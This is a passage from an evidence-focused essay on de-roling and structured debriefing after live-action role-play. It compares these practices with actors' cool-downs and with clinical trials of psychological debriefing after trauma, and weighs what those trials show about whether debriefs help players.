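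Players may also have more to work through after ten minutes of de-roling. At the American run of the larp *Mad About the Boy*, players formed groups of three "de-roleing buddies" and exchanged email addresses so that they could talk seriously later.

### What to keep and what to discard

Gualeni and colleagues divide de-roling techniques into those that emphasise the boundary between person and role and those that help people reflect on what to keep from the role. Which kind to use depends partly on whether a character is something to get rid of.

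The case for discarding the whole role is strongest for people who have trouble telling it from themselves. Drama therapists want a firm barrier between role and self for clients with conditions such as schizophrenia, and inviting those clients to keep parts of a character could be risky. There are also practical reasons for other players to discard the whole role. They end a larp exhausted and often elated, which is a bad time to revise their personalities. A character's qualities also may not work outside the fiction. The Duke could finish his sentences because he had soldiers, but Karin's colleagues may find her rude if she tries to do the same.

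But a role can also show people that they are capable of something. In psychodrama, a member who has played someone's self-love may ask to keep part of it while de-roling, and therapists consider this reasonable. Arias, who trained as an actor, played a confident and resilient young woman and noticed that she became more confident in her own life. Missandei, in Orazi and van Laer's study, found it useful to keep behaving impulsively. These people would have lost what they valued most if a ritual had required them to leave everything behind. Larpers mostly favour letting players keep parts of a role, and By Night Studios' *Ritualizing LARP* includes this in its definition of de-roleing.

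Both positions may overestimate how far players can choose what they keep from a character. The larpers in Málaga who reached for their missing holsters had not chosen to keep the reflex, and announcing that they were leaving it behind would hardly have removed it. Such habits probably fade as ordinary life stops rewarding them. Naming a trait is better understood as stating an intention, and its main use may be to help the player notice the trait when it reappears after the larp.

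A deeper objection to the idea of returning to oneself is Goffman's argument that people play roles in everyday life too. If so, Karin gives up the Duke only to resume the roles of teacher, neighbour and daughter. Gualeni and colleagues accept that this is a problem for the notion of an ordinary self, but they keep the notion because therapy depends on it and because people need to distinguish a temporary identity from the one they live with. That distinction is probably enough for a larper like Karin, who can make it without a theory of the self.

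Some players would rather not de-role in a group. Tampere University's *Post-Play Activities as Part of Larp Design*, a summary of a paper by a larp writer named Brown, warns that an activity which doesn't suit the game or the players can cause bad feeling and even confrontations. A player who was never very involved may find a solemn farewell to the character ridiculous.

### Why scholars of games overlooked it

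Gualeni and colleagues were surprised to find so little in game studies about how players leave a role. Scholars had written at length about how players come to feel present in a game world, but hardly anything about how that feeling ends.

They explain that these scholars never thought the player was completely inside the character. Someone who steers a figure on a screen also knows that they are holding a controller, and their attention moves between the two positions. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine had observed something similar in the early 1980s among people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*. They switched all evening between talking as a character, discussing the rules as a player and chatting as a friend, so they would hardly notice leaving the character for the last time. Fine thought that stepping out of the role had fairly light consequences.

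If frequently switching in and out of character does make it easier to leave a role, players who stay in character day and night at a larp miss that practice. This would count against Leonard and Thurman's advice to avoid stepping out of the fiction too often. However, an evening of tabletop role-play is also shorter than a larp and much less physical, so comparing the two cannot show that switching makes the difference.

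Gualeni and colleagues suspect that virtual reality will bring digital games closer to larp. They propose that people need de-roling more when they have invested more in the role, through long preparation, long play, rich sensory detail or a lack of chances to step out. One of their examples supports this hypothesis less than it might seem to. Several airlines make pilots wait before flying after a simulator session, but they do so because the simulated motion can upset pilots' balance for hours, which has little to do with identity.

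### What is known about actors

Actors ought to be the best people to study, since they may put on and take off the same role eight times a week. According to ArtsHub's *Out of character*, almost 40 per cent of respondents to the 2015 Australian Actors' Wellbeing Study had trouble shaking off intense emotional or physical roles. Arias quotes a student who caught himself crossing the campus with his character's walk and bad attitude to everything he saw, and wondered whether it had gone too far.

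*Sport and dance benefit from performance psychology* (Norrish, 2025) notes that actors also have more anxiety, depression and substance abuse than the general population. This shouldn't all be blamed on the characters they play, because actors also live with unstable incomes, regular rejection and directors who have a lot of power over them, and any of these could make a person unhappy. American Theatre's *Cooling Down* (2017) reports that researchers are unsure whether or how acting affects well-being.

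Famous cases provide little evidence about de-roling. Heath Ledger died in 2008, not long after playing the Joker. His death prompted a student project in Kansas on de-roling, and Ihidero attributes the death to Ledger's inability to leave the role. The New York medical examiner found that he died of an accidental overdose of prescription drugs, which doesn't establish whether the role contributed.

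Drama schools seem to teach actors how to enter a character much more thoroughly than how to leave one. In Konstantin Stanislavski's system, actors ask themselves what they would do in the character's position. Lee Strasberg's method goes further by having them relive the sights, smells and feelings of an event in their own past to produce the character's emotion. Arias, who learned such exercises as a student, says that teachers typically leave no time afterwards to deal with the feelings they bring up. De-roling may be a poor fit for Strasberg's method anyway, because even if an actor declares that she isn't the grieving widow, the grief she used on stage was her own.

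People who play patients for medical students describe the opposite approach in *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*. One compares the role to a coat that holds all the character's problems and that the actor can take off and hang up. Another played a scene about receiving bad news about 28 times at an exam and did not find it taxing, because none of it came from personal experience. How someone builds a role may matter more than how they leave it, though a short exam scene is also much easier to leave than a three-day larp.

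A few teachers have developed ways for actors to step out of a role, though many actors go to the bar instead. Susana Bloch created Alba Emoting, in which actors produce an emotion through breathing, posture and facial expression, without calling up a memory, and then use a "step-out" procedure to return to neutral. Some trainers tell actors to carry a personal object on stage as a reminder of who they are. Arias found no studies of Alba Emoting with actors and none showing that carrying an object works.

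Panoutsos (2021), in *The theatre actor's post-performance needs and the role of the cool-down*, suggests that part of the problem may not concern the character. He interviewed 16 professional actors and tried a cool-down routine with three theatre companies, one in Athens and two in London. Actors come off stage full of adrenaline, hungry and tired, and then have to be charming to visitors. They had learned to warm up as students and still did, but the cool-down was unfamiliar to them. Panoutsos distinguishes the cool-down from de-roling. The same distinction would be useful in larp, where a player who feels strange after the game may need food and sleep more than a de-roling ritual.

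Actors who worry about never getting out of a character may resist getting fully into it, Erin Mee told American Theatre while she was preparing a workshop on recovery at the Tisch School of the Arts in New York. If she is right, a reliable way to leave a character would let larpers play more intensely, and organisers could test for this benefit.

Ihidero's study in Nigeria shows why players' own judgments of whether de-roling worked are hard to rely on. In February 2020, acting students at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria took part in a two-week workshop in which men played women and women played men. Four days later, their teachers asked what they had done to leave these and earlier roles. The students had returned costumes, thrown themselves into other work or tried to forget, and they commonly prayed not to live out the character's life. They believed these methods worked, but admitted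 that they still answered to the names of characters they had played and sometimes used the characters' lines. Two men who had played a cockroach king and his minister had begun to question existence and felt that they would meet the king's catastrophic end.

The teachers then led the group through physical exercises and had them replay intense scenes, stopping to reflect on what the characters had done. This is more demanding than shaking one's arms and resembles the therapists' idea of distance. However, still answering to an old character's name might be a sign of trouble, or the name might just be a nickname that friends enjoy. Ihidero doesn't say how much it bothered anyone.

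*Research project looks at how de-roling may help actors shed intense roles* (Tinkler, 2014) describes a plan at Kansas State University that came closest to a proper comparison. In 2013 the university staged *columbinus*, a play about the Columbine school shooting, with actors close in age to the characters. Sally Bailey, who directs the drama therapy programme, taught the cast to de-role. The play's director believed that de-roling and the actors' support for one another had helped them cope. Daijah Porchia, a student, interviewed six of the eight actors, and she and Bailey intended to compare their answers with those of actors who had been in similarly intense productions without de-roling.

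No results of that comparison appear to have been published, and no other study seems to have compared actors or larpers who de-roled with those who did not. Even the Kansas design would have left doubts about the effect of de-roling, because the two groups would have been in different plays with different colleagues. Larps offer a better opportunity because organisers often run the same larp several times. They could randomly assign players to a de-roling circle or to ten minutes of tea and conversation, then ask everyone a week later how they felt about their characters and one another.

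The advice to de-role is spreading to new occupations. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for red-teamers, people who test AI systems by trying to make them produce harmful material. Red-teamers can spend hours playing a white supremacist, and some report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. The paper cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, even when the learner appeared only as text. This is a good reason to take the testers' distress seriously, but de-roling comes from actors, who rarely use it and have not tested whether it works.

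## The structured debrief

In the example of Karin and her Duke, the six players went to another room for the debrief after de-roling. In a debrief, each player takes a turn to talk seriously about how the larp affected them.

### War stories, reveals and awards

Most talk after a larp consists of war stories, in which players recount what happened to their characters, usually in a funny or excited tone even when the events were grim. In *Returning to the Real World*, Bowman argues that telling these stories helps players. It turns their jumbled impressions into an ordered account, and each retelling fixes that account more firmly in memory. Joking also gives players some distance from their characters, and hearing how others saw the same events strengthens the ties between them.

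But a war story has to be exciting. Suppose a player in the Duke's household left the hall during the flogging because it reminded her of her stepfather. Saying so over dinner would spoil the mood, and she probably knows it, so she tells a funny story instead or says nothing. Bowman describes play cultures that discourage such admissions more directly, stressing alibi so strongly that anyone who admits to being upset is told that it's just a game or to "walk it off".

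Organisers also run activities that look like debriefs because people sit together and take turns. In a game wrap, which follows a larp that isn't part of a campaign, players reveal their characters' secrets and true motives. In an award session, each player nominates someone who made the larp better for them. In a feedback session, players may criticise the rules or the plot to help the organisers. Bowman thinks these activities usually resemble war stories more than debriefs. This is because of what players are asked. When the group asks for secrets, the woman who left the hall can say that her character was poisoning the Duke, but talking about her stepfather wouldn't answer the question. A feedback session invites complaints, but there her distress becomes a criticism of the scene, made in front of the people who wrote it.

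### From two hours to ten minutes

Bowman developed her own format for a campaign larp with three-day games. Players who want to take part form groups of three to six and spend two hours talking over dinner. In the first round, or the first two, each player describes their most profound emotional experience of the game. In the last round, each describes their happiest moment.

Group size greatly affects how much each person can say. In 120 minutes, six players doing three rounds get less than seven minutes per turn, while three players doing two rounds get twenty.

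Karin might say in her first turn that she enjoyed giving orders until she noticed how quietly everyone watched the flogging. Jonas, who played the servant, would then answer the same question about his own weekend instead of responding to what she said. The question doesn't assume that anything bad happened, so a player whose strongest moment was a wedding can talk about that.

The final round is meant to remind players why they enjoy larping. Their answers can still be dark. In one of Bowman's examples, a player laughed inwardly with delight while another character shouted at her terrified character. Bowman prefers stories of connection, such as one character putting a hand on a frightened character's shoulder. A player with no happy moment to report can only pass, and may find this round harder than the first.

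Bowman also describes a much faster version, from two instructional videos by *Larps from the Factory*, a collection of ready-to-run larps. Players talk in pairs for two or three minutes, and then each speaks to the whole group for thirty seconds. That is too short to explain why a scene hurt, but players have already had a chance to tell their partner. The moderator can also use the statements to notice someone who needs a longer conversation.

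Two experienced larpers published guides in 2013. Eirik Fatland, who had felt such pain at the debrief after *1942*, wrote *Debriefing Intense Larps 101* in July, and Lizzie Stark published *How to Run a Post-Larp Debrief* in December. In Bowman's special journal issue *Role-playing and Simulation in Education* (2016), Brodie Atwater reviewed both guides along with Bowman's article. Atwater found that all three methods use support from the group after play to replace the feeling of safety that lets people open themselves to intense scenes during it.

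Nurses who train in simulated emergencies also debrief, but with more focus on performance. Atwater summarises a six-step model by Kristina Dreifuerst. The teacher explains the rules of the discussion, asks open questions about the students' feelings, and then turns to how well they did and how they could improve. The group next analyses particular events using a conceptual framework, hears a summary of the main points, and considers a hypothetical case with different circumstances. Only one of the six steps is about feelings, and an expert evaluates how the students acted. A larp moderator has no correct performance to compare with Karin's Duke, and their main job is to make sure everyone is heard.

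### What the moderator does

Organisers are often overwhelmed with logistics at the end of a larp, so someone else can moderate. Bowman asks only that the moderator have some experience in leading group exercises. The moderator divides the time equally, with a timer if necessary, and lets anyone pass. When a player starts a long account of a battle, the moderator reminds them to "cut to the emotional chase". If the conversation becomes heated or accusatory, the moderator encourages players to speak of their characters in the third person.

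About a decade later, Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues gave very similar rules in *Safety and Community Container Setting*, the safety chapter of an Uppsala University textbook on role-playing game design. They call a debrief structured if a facilitator or group member moderates it and players take turns answering the same question, with roughly equal time and the option to pass. An unstructured debrief is a serious conversation without those restrictions.

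The textbook also discourages crosstalk, in which players respond to one another's comments. Zerka Moreno kept interpretation and advice out of the sharing in psychodrama for the same reason. If Karin explains to Jonas what his fear really meant, he loses his turn to talk about it himself.

A drawback of a strict ban on crosstalk is that someone who has just described a painful scene gets no reply, and the next person may go on to talk about something happier, such as a wedding. Anywear Academy's *Debrief Template*, a script for a larp-based youth camp, instead has staff ask questions that help each speaker elaborate. But that conversation is deliberately light. Each day, participants say how it went, what stood out and what cool thing somebody designed, and staff use the answers to adjust the schedule. After a heavier larp, a moderator could allow a brief thank-you after each turn and leave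 longer replies until the rounds are over.

The right to pass also depends on how the moderator responds when a player uses it. If the first player to pass gets a concerned look and a follow-up question, the others will conclude that passing isn't really allowed.

As in de-roling, a complaint about what a player did needs to be dealt with outside the debrief. Bowman and colleagues recommend a safety team, ideally separate from the main organisers, to receive these complaints and decide what to do about them.

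### Should victim and villain share a group?

Organisers disagree about whether players like Karin and Jonas should debrief together. Those who separate them want both to speak freely. Jonas may not want to tell Karin that she frightened him, and she may not want to admit to him that she enjoyed it. The same applies to players whose characters were lovers and quarrelled badly. Organisers who keep everyone together hope that players will learn from one another's perspectives and develop empathy.

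Montola's interviews support both separate and shared debriefs. A separate group might have helped the player in *Gang Rape* who felt too guilty to ask for attention, while a shared debrief might have let the player of The Man in *The Journey* meet their tormentor's player out of character.

In *Returning to the Real World*, Bowman suggests a compromise in which the debrief moves in stages from small groups to a large one, so that players can decide how much to say at each stage. The moderator could also ask both players privately beforehand whether they want to be separated, and separate them if either does. In a 2016 guest post for the gaming site Geek Native, Bowman advises players whose characters had a conflict or romance to contact each other after the larp, get to know each other out of character and discuss boundaries for future play. They can do this in private, after they have both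 slept.

### *Mad About the Boy* in Connecticut

The American run of *Mad About the Boy* used a tiered debrief of this kind. Margrete Raaum, Tor Kjetil Edland and Trine Lise Lindahl wrote the larp in Norway. It is set after an event that has killed the men. A committee evaluates the surviving women, most of them in groups of three, as potential mothers. Stark and a team of American organisers ran it with the Norwegians for women at a campsite in Orange, Connecticut, from 5 to 7 October 2012. Bowman (2012), who played a widow named Theresa, collected participants' accounts in *The Book of Mad About the Boy*.

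Stark had reasons to plan carefully for the end. In an interview in the book, she said she feared that people might not know what they were getting into and that someone would have a bad experience. Many who wanted to come had never larped. The experienced American players were used to rule systems and a plot, whereas this larp relied on relationships and feelings. Stark wanted it to be emotionally intense, but found it hard to tell people so beforehand because it made her sound "mystical and new-agey". She had chosen this larp partly because it included workshops and debriefs, and its themes were less extreme than those of some other Nordic larps.

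The debrief lasted a couple of hours. According to *Returning to the Real World*, players talked first one-on-one, then in small groups, then in larger ones, and finally all together. Starting in pairs gives each player more time to talk. If thirty players spoke for three minutes each in the full group, the session would take an hour and a half, and each player would spend 87 minutes listening. In pairs, everyone can talk for ten minutes in a total of twenty. Players who don't want to address the full group can then stay silent, because they have already talked to someone.

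The players also had their "de-roleing buddies" to write to, and for at least a week they shared their experiences on the group's mailing list. Bowman calls this sharing "compulsive", apparently because the players could hardly stop. A mailing list has advantages over an in-person debrief because there is no time limit, and players can think for a day before answering or leave a message unread.

Bowman drew on the mailing list, questionnaires, public posts and a private role-playing forum for the book. Where possible, she set in-character reflections in italics and out-of-character comments in ordinary type. She used character names for most players, which gave them some privacy. The organisers had obtained permission to use each person's text and pictures.

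The amount that players wrote is weaker evidence of a need to share than it appears, because the organisers had told them in advance that they would document the larp and had asked them to share their thoughts throughout. Bowman notes that nobody objected to the use of their material, and takes this as a sign that the response was mostly positive. She may be right, but a player who had a miserable weekend could have written very little. All the players were also offered the same pairs, groups, buddies and mailing list, so even if they recovered well, we cannot tell which of these helped.

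### The debrief in the Uppsala textbook

In 2014, Bowman described the structured debrief as a practice that some Nordic and American groups had recently started. Bowman and colleagues now strongly recommend both de-roling and debriefing after any transformative role-playing game, meaning one designed to help its players change or learn. They say the debrief should offer emotional support and also help players work out what they have learned, which makes them more likely to apply it elsewhere. This makes the larp debrief more like the one for nurses, though no expert grades the players' answers.

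The textbook also recommends renaming war stories "narrativizing", because the original term can be insensitive to people who have experienced war. It still regards the practice as good for de-roling and for the community, but less reliable for deeper processing.

Maury Brown, in the paper that Tampere University summarised, considers debriefing more suitable for larps with heavy or intense emotional content. But Bowman points out that light larps sometimes take players by surprise, particularly when something in the game recalls an old trauma. An organiser who judges by theme alone will miss those players. The fast version seems a reasonable choice for a light larp, because it takes only a few minutes and still gives those players a chance to talk.

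The textbook acknowledges that some players don't feel they need a debrief and that others aren't ready for one right after play. For intense larps, it suggests holding debriefing calls three days later. By then players have slept, gone back to work and found out which feelings lasted. Ashley, the *Conscience* player who kept a diary, still had feelings as strong as ever on the day such a call would have taken place.

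A debrief may also uncover more than a group of larpers can handle. Atwater insists that debriefing isn't therapy, but thinks it could reveal lasting emotions that need more than a single session of peer support. Bowman and colleagues expect safety teams to know when a crisis is beyond them, and to have the contact details of counsellors and crisis hotlines ready. They also warn that candour can be dangerous in some places, such as prisons, where a debrief should not lead inmates to reveal anything personally or legally sensitive because confidentiality is hard to guarantee.

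Bowman suggests that organisers hold a debrief of their own, since running a larp can leave them exhausted and feeling unappreciated. This is also a good reason to find someone else to moderate the players' session.

### Objections

Some players don't want to discuss their feelings in front of a group and resent pressure to do so. Bowman replies that players should be free to skip the session or pass when their turn comes, though she also wants organisers to encourage them strongly to attend. A tired player can find it hard to tell strong encouragement from an order, and the right to pass doesn't help someone who would rather not be in the room. During play, Bowman and colleagues recommend a rule that "the door is always open", under which players can leave without explanation and, if they are willing, check in with the facilitator later. Organisers could apply the same rule to the debrief.

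Critics of mandatory debriefs also question whether they serve players or organisers. Organisers want to know whether their larp produced the emotions they intended, and a player who felt something else may come away thinking they played it wrong. Holding design feedback separately or choosing a moderator who didn't write the larp would reduce this problem.

A debrief also takes time that players could spend on the larp itself, cleaning up or getting home, as Hon did after *Eclipse*. Bowman suggests using a timer and telling shorter stories, and her practice of combining the debrief with dinner also helps. Organisers of international larps can at least announce the debrief time before players book their flights.

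Players who dislike having other people reframe their experience raise a harder objection. Someone who had a quiet, happy weekend may listen to five accounts of anguish and begin to wonder what they missed. Others prefer to think alone first and talk when they feel ready. Bowman answers that a formal debrief is only one way to deal with a larp, and that players can also do so informally, in pairs or alone. This is true, but it only supports letting these players skip the debrief. The tiers don't solve the problem either, because they let players limit what they say but not what they hear. Bowman's account of war stories strengthens the objection. If retelling a larp shapes how a player remembers it, listening to the group's version could plausibly do the same. A player who worries about this could write down their own version before joining a debrief, or wait for a call a few days later.

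Finally, some larpers believe that debriefs encourage a "culture of victimhood", in which a few people's distress gets more attention than everyone else's enjoyment and affects how the whole event is seen. The structured format partly addresses this, because a timer gives contented players as much time as unhappy ones, and everyone is asked to share something good in the last round. Bowman also fears the opposite culture, where people in distress learn to keep quiet. She argues that serious sharing will seem less strange the more often groups hold debriefs.

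Her critics could accept that prediction and still object, because they worry that it could become the norm for players to feel that a larp has to hurt to be worth discussing. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a typical debrief is spent on distress, so the dispute rests on impressions from different groups. Moderators can check their own group by noticing whether anyone feels free to say only that they had a nice weekend.

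## Evidence on whether debriefing helps

Upset people often feel better within days, even without a debrief. Many larpers believe in debriefs because they have seen players arrive upset, talk for an hour or two and feel better within days, but only a comparison with similar players who had no debrief could show how much the talking contributed.

In *We Need to Talk*, Atwater (2016) reviewed what larpers, therapists, teachers and trauma researchers had written about debriefing, and found no evidence that it makes larp safer. Atwater still supports debriefing as "a transitional tool rather than a salve". It gives players time to strengthen the social bonds that let them play together, and to think about what they did. An organiser who writes a harsher scene because players can talk about it afterwards is therefore relying on protection for which Atwater found no evidence. Atwater asks organisers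 to take responsibility for the content itself.

This finding is less damning than it sounds. The larp texts in the review are mostly guides and theory, which weren't meant to measure anything. The controlled trials come from clinical work, where "debriefing" means something else.

### A session to prevent trauma

Psychological debriefing is a clinical session held soon after a real traumatic event, meant mainly to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive the event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it and remain on guard. The leader of the session asks participants what happened, what they thought and how they felt, explains that their reactions are normal, and helps them plan for the future. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, trace the method to attempts to maintain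 soldiers' morale after combat. It spread to civilian life in the 1980s, and some British police forces, and banks in Britain and Australia, made it compulsory for staff after a traumatic incident.

Jonathan Bisson had learned about psychological debriefing as a psychiatrist in the British Army and used it in his practice before testing it. He and his colleagues recruited 133 adults with burns in South Wales and randomly assigned them to a debriefing, either alone or as a couple, or to no intervention. An interviewer who did not know which patients had been debriefed assessed 110 of them three and thirteen months later. At thirteen months, 26 per cent of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9 per cent of the others (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997, *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*).

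The trial is weak evidence that debriefing causes PTSD, even though the rate was nearly three times as high among debriefed patients, because random assignment had produced unequal groups. The debriefed patients had more severe burns and more distress at the start, and both were associated with a poorer outcome. Bisson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, found that early depression and the extent of the burn predicted patients' later symptoms, but debriefing did not explain a significant share of the differences between patients. Debriefing was meant to prevent PTSD, and the trial offers no sign that it does.

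### Fifteen trials

Rose, Bisson and their colleagues reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses trials of medical treatments. They looked for randomised trials of a single debriefing session held within four weeks of a traumatic event, and later updates brought the total to fifteen. The participants included people injured in accidents, victims of violent crime, women who had given birth or miscarried, and soldiers. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and only nine provided data the reviewers could use in their statistical comparisons.

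Debriefing did not reduce PTSD at any point. One to four months after the event, debriefed participants reported slightly more severe symptoms than those who were not debriefed. The difference was 0.11, on the same kind of scale as the *d* used for ego depletion, and could easily be due to chance. At six to thirteen months, the difference was 0.26 and barely statistically significant. By then, debriefed participants also had somewhat worse depression (0.33).

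Rose and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.51 for PTSD after about a year, meaning that the odds of having the disorder were about two and a half times as high with debriefing as without it. But this number comes from the burn trial alone. It is that trial's result, calculated differently, so it isn't a second piece of evidence for harm.

Separate evidence of harm comes from *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, a trial with 106 hospital patients. Clinicians debriefed one group within 48 hours of the accident. Three years later, the researchers could still follow up 61 patients. Among those who had been most distressed at the start, the debriefed patients were doing worse than the others, while debriefing made no difference to patients who had been less distressed. This is worrying because the most distressed people are the ones a debrief is supposed to help.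 But the comparison appears, from the statistics, to have involved only about sixteen people.

Rose and colleagues suggest several ways a debriefing could do harm. Describing a terrible event brings back the fear, and in longer treatments people repeat the description until the fear subsides. A single session may end before that happens. Someone who is ashamed of what they did during the event may feel worse after describing it, particularly if they leave out the shameful part. If the leader lists common symptoms, people may come to expect them. Some people cope by not thinking about the event for a while, and a debriefing interrupts this. None of the trials tested these explanations.

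The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* classifies the method as potentially harmful and without research support.

The trials also show why so many practitioners thought debriefing worked. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006) randomly assigned 236 survivors of recent traumatic events to a session about their feelings, a session of information about stress, or no session. Over six months, symptoms decreased in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. A clinician who saw only the debriefed survivors would have watched them improve and could reasonably have credited the session.

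### Debriefing in groups

Rose and colleagues could pool only sessions for individuals or, in the burn trial, sometimes couples. They therefore declined to draw any conclusion about groups, although psychological debriefing began as a group method.

Rose and colleagues did describe one large group trial, but they could not yet combine its data with the rest. Amy Adler, Brett Litz and colleagues, who published the trial in 2008, divided 1,050 American soldiers on a peacekeeping mission into 62 groups. Of these, 23 had a debriefing, 20 had a class on stress and 19 only filled in surveys. Trained professionals led the debriefings, and the researchers taped the sessions to check that the leaders followed the method. They followed up the soldiers three and nine months later. In the early results the team gave Rose and colleagues, the three conditions did not differ on any behavioural outcome.

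This trial is much stronger than most because it included a thousand soldiers. But soldiers in the same platoon share officers, duties and moods, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers would. Even so, a badly run session or a very small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

A trial at Swinburne University in Australia came closer to the conditions of a larp. Devilly and Annab (2008), in *A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing*, showed 64 students a ten-minute video of paramedics attending to dead and injured people after a real road accident. Immediately afterwards, half the students had a structured group debriefing. The others had tea and biscuits and could chat. The students found the video distressing, but a month later the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or trauma symptoms.

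The debriefed students did differ from the others in one respect, which was that a month later they remembered a stronger wish to talk to someone about the video. Devilly and Annab suggest that cognitive dissonance may explain this. People are uncomfortable when their behaviour and beliefs don't match, and may adjust the beliefs. A student who had spent time discussing a video might conclude that she had needed to. If this also happens in larp, players who say they needed the debrief may believe this partly because they had one.

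This affects how much weight to give Montola's interviewee, who was sure they would have coped less well without two debriefs. They may be right, but nobody can observe how they would have felt without the debriefs. Devilly and Annab also point out that most people appreciate being debriefed, and that their satisfaction seems unrelated to how well they recover. Players' feedback on whether they liked a debrief will therefore not show whether it helped.

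The student trial had about 32 people in each condition, so it could have missed anything short of a fairly large effect. Watching a video for ten minutes is also much less involving than playing a refugee for four days. Tea and biscuits were a good comparison, though, because larpers who skip the debrief usually talk to each other anyway, at the party or in the car home. A formal debrief has to achieve something that those conversations don't.

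The most favorable evidence for group debriefing comes from a study of 67 volunteer firefighters in South Australia. After a potentially traumatic call-out, researchers randomly assigned whole fire brigades to debriefing, a stress management class, or screening alone. The debriefed firefighters later drank less alcohol than those who were only screened, and reported a better quality of life than those who took the class. Debriefing had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress or general distress. The researchers compared debriefing with two alternatives on four outcomes, and two of these eight comparisons showed a difference, so the benefits are worth testing again but not yet well established. The results suggest that a study of larp debriefs should look beyond distress, for example at how players sleep, work and get on with one another.

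Talking in a group can also change what people remember. Devilly, Varker and colleagues showed 61 people a very stressful video and debriefed some of them in groups. In one condition, someone working for the experimenters posed as a participant and mentioned three false details. A month later, people in that condition were more likely than the others to recall the false details as facts.

Some larpers object to debriefs because hearing other people's versions may distort their own memories, and this experiment gives them some support. Because the false details were deliberate, it shows only that a debrief can spread errors. But honest mistakes may spread the same way, and they could matter a great deal if a player has a complaint. Suppose Jonas thinks he gave the agreed signal to stop the flogging and Karin thinks he didn't. After an hour's discussion, the other players may all remember the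 same version, whether or not it is true. A safety team would do better to ask witnesses separately, before the debrief.

### How far the trauma trials apply to larp

Atwater argues that the findings of harm should not be generalised to larp. The burn patients and the participants in the Cochrane comparisons had individual sessions, often days after a real trauma, whereas larpers usually talk in a group right after a fictional event.

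The point about groups is correct for the Cochrane comparisons, but it doesn't strengthen the case for larp debriefs much, because the group trials found no reduction in trauma symptoms either. Atwater also compares the larp debrief to group therapy, which is effective and can work when led by peers. But group therapy normally continues for many sessions, while a larp debrief happens once, among tired people who may not meet again for a year. In that respect it is closer to the psychological debriefings that failed.

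Evidence on timing gives Atwater some support. The Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006) summarises a trial in which 77 people had a debriefing either within ten hours of the event or more than 48 hours after it. Those who had it early reported much milder symptoms. The trial had no group without debriefing, so early sessions may have helped or late ones may have hurt. But the road-accident patients did no better despite having their sessions within 48 hours, and the Swinburne students gained nothing measurable from talking immediately. Larp debriefs are also not always immediate. The Uppsala textbook, for example, suggests calls three days later.

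The most important difference is that a larp scene is fictional. A burn patient has been in real danger and may have permanent scars, whereas Karin and Jonas both knew that the flogging was staged, and either could have stopped it. Few players are likely to develop PTSD from such a scene, so a debrief could prevent few cases and would probably cause few. For most players, then, the trauma trials are a poor guide to the risks of a debrief. The trials found no benefits, but if they had, they would be an equally poor guide to those.

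But larp debriefs can also bring up real events. Citing earlier work by Bowman and Evan Torner, Atwater says that role-play is more likely to revive an old trauma than to create a new one. When Ashley talked about the scene from *Conscience*, for example, he was also talking about his memories of something that had happened to a friend. The Cochrane trials don't cover old traumas, because they dealt with events in the previous four weeks. They also excluded people with known psychiatric disorders, so they provide almost no information about the players whom organisers worry about most. Although Atwater's argument shows that nobody should assume these players will be harmed, it gives no reason to think they will be safe.

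Some of the possible causes of harm could also apply after a larp. Players whose characters did terrible things sometimes feel ashamed, and may find it harder to explain why in front of a group. A moderator who warns everyone about a crash in the coming week might make some players expect one. A player who would rather not think about the game for a few days may be coping well. Letting players pass or stay away altogether would reduce all these risks with no downside. Rose and colleagues mention psychological first aid as a possible alternative after trauma, but add that it also needs testing. It offers practical and social support, and the survivor guides any discussion of the event.

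Larp debriefs also have a different aim. Clinicians hoped to prevent an illness, while Atwater wants to help players return to ordinary life after the game. A debrief could help with that return even if it doesn't prevent illness. Researchers could test this as they could test de-roling, by randomly assigning players to either a debrief or tea and conversation.

### Debriefing for learning

Teachers who use simulations debrief students for a different reason, to help them do better next time. Atwater connects this with the psychologist David Kolb's theory of learning, in which people do something, reflect on it, form an idea about how it happened and test that idea under different conditions. A nursing student who gives a drug too late may discover in the debrief that she was waiting for permission. At the next simulated emergency, she can try asking for it sooner.

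Dreifuerst's six-step model for nurses follows this sequence closely, since it ends with a hypothetical case that lets students test what they have learned. Karin, however, will probably never play the Duke again. Even if researchers showed that debriefing improves nurses' performance, we would still know little about whether it eases a larper's return.

Some advice applies to both kinds of debrief. Nicholson's *Completing the Experience*, which covers educational games, recommends moving to a different place for the debrief, because it is hard to step back from an activity while still in the place where it happened. Karin's group did this when they left the Duke's hall. Nicholson also advises teachers not to grade what students say in a debrief, since students who expect a grade will be less honest about their failures. Larp organisers face a similar problem when they moderate a debrief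 of their own game.

Nicholson gives another reason to debrief after a simulation goes badly, which is that people can still learn from it if a skilled facilitator helps them examine it. The same may be true of larp. A player who had a miserable weekend might work out that she should avoid characters who have no friends, even if the debrief doesn't make her any less miserable. But Nicholson's paper describes debriefing models and exercises for game designers, and does not measure how much anyone learned. Educational larps would be a good place to measure this, because teachers can test what students know or can do afterwards.

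### "It was only a game"

Rose and colleagues left out one kind of debriefing, in which psychologists tell participants the truth after deceiving them in an experiment. It is relevant here because these participants, like players at the end of a larp, are meant to stop treating something as real.

In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested how well debriefing works. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. Afterwards, the experimenters admitted that they had decided the results in advance. Participants who had been told they did well still thought more highly of their ability at the task than those who had been told they did badly. In a second experiment, observers who watched the participants and heard the experimenters admit the deception also kept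 their impressions of the participants' ability.

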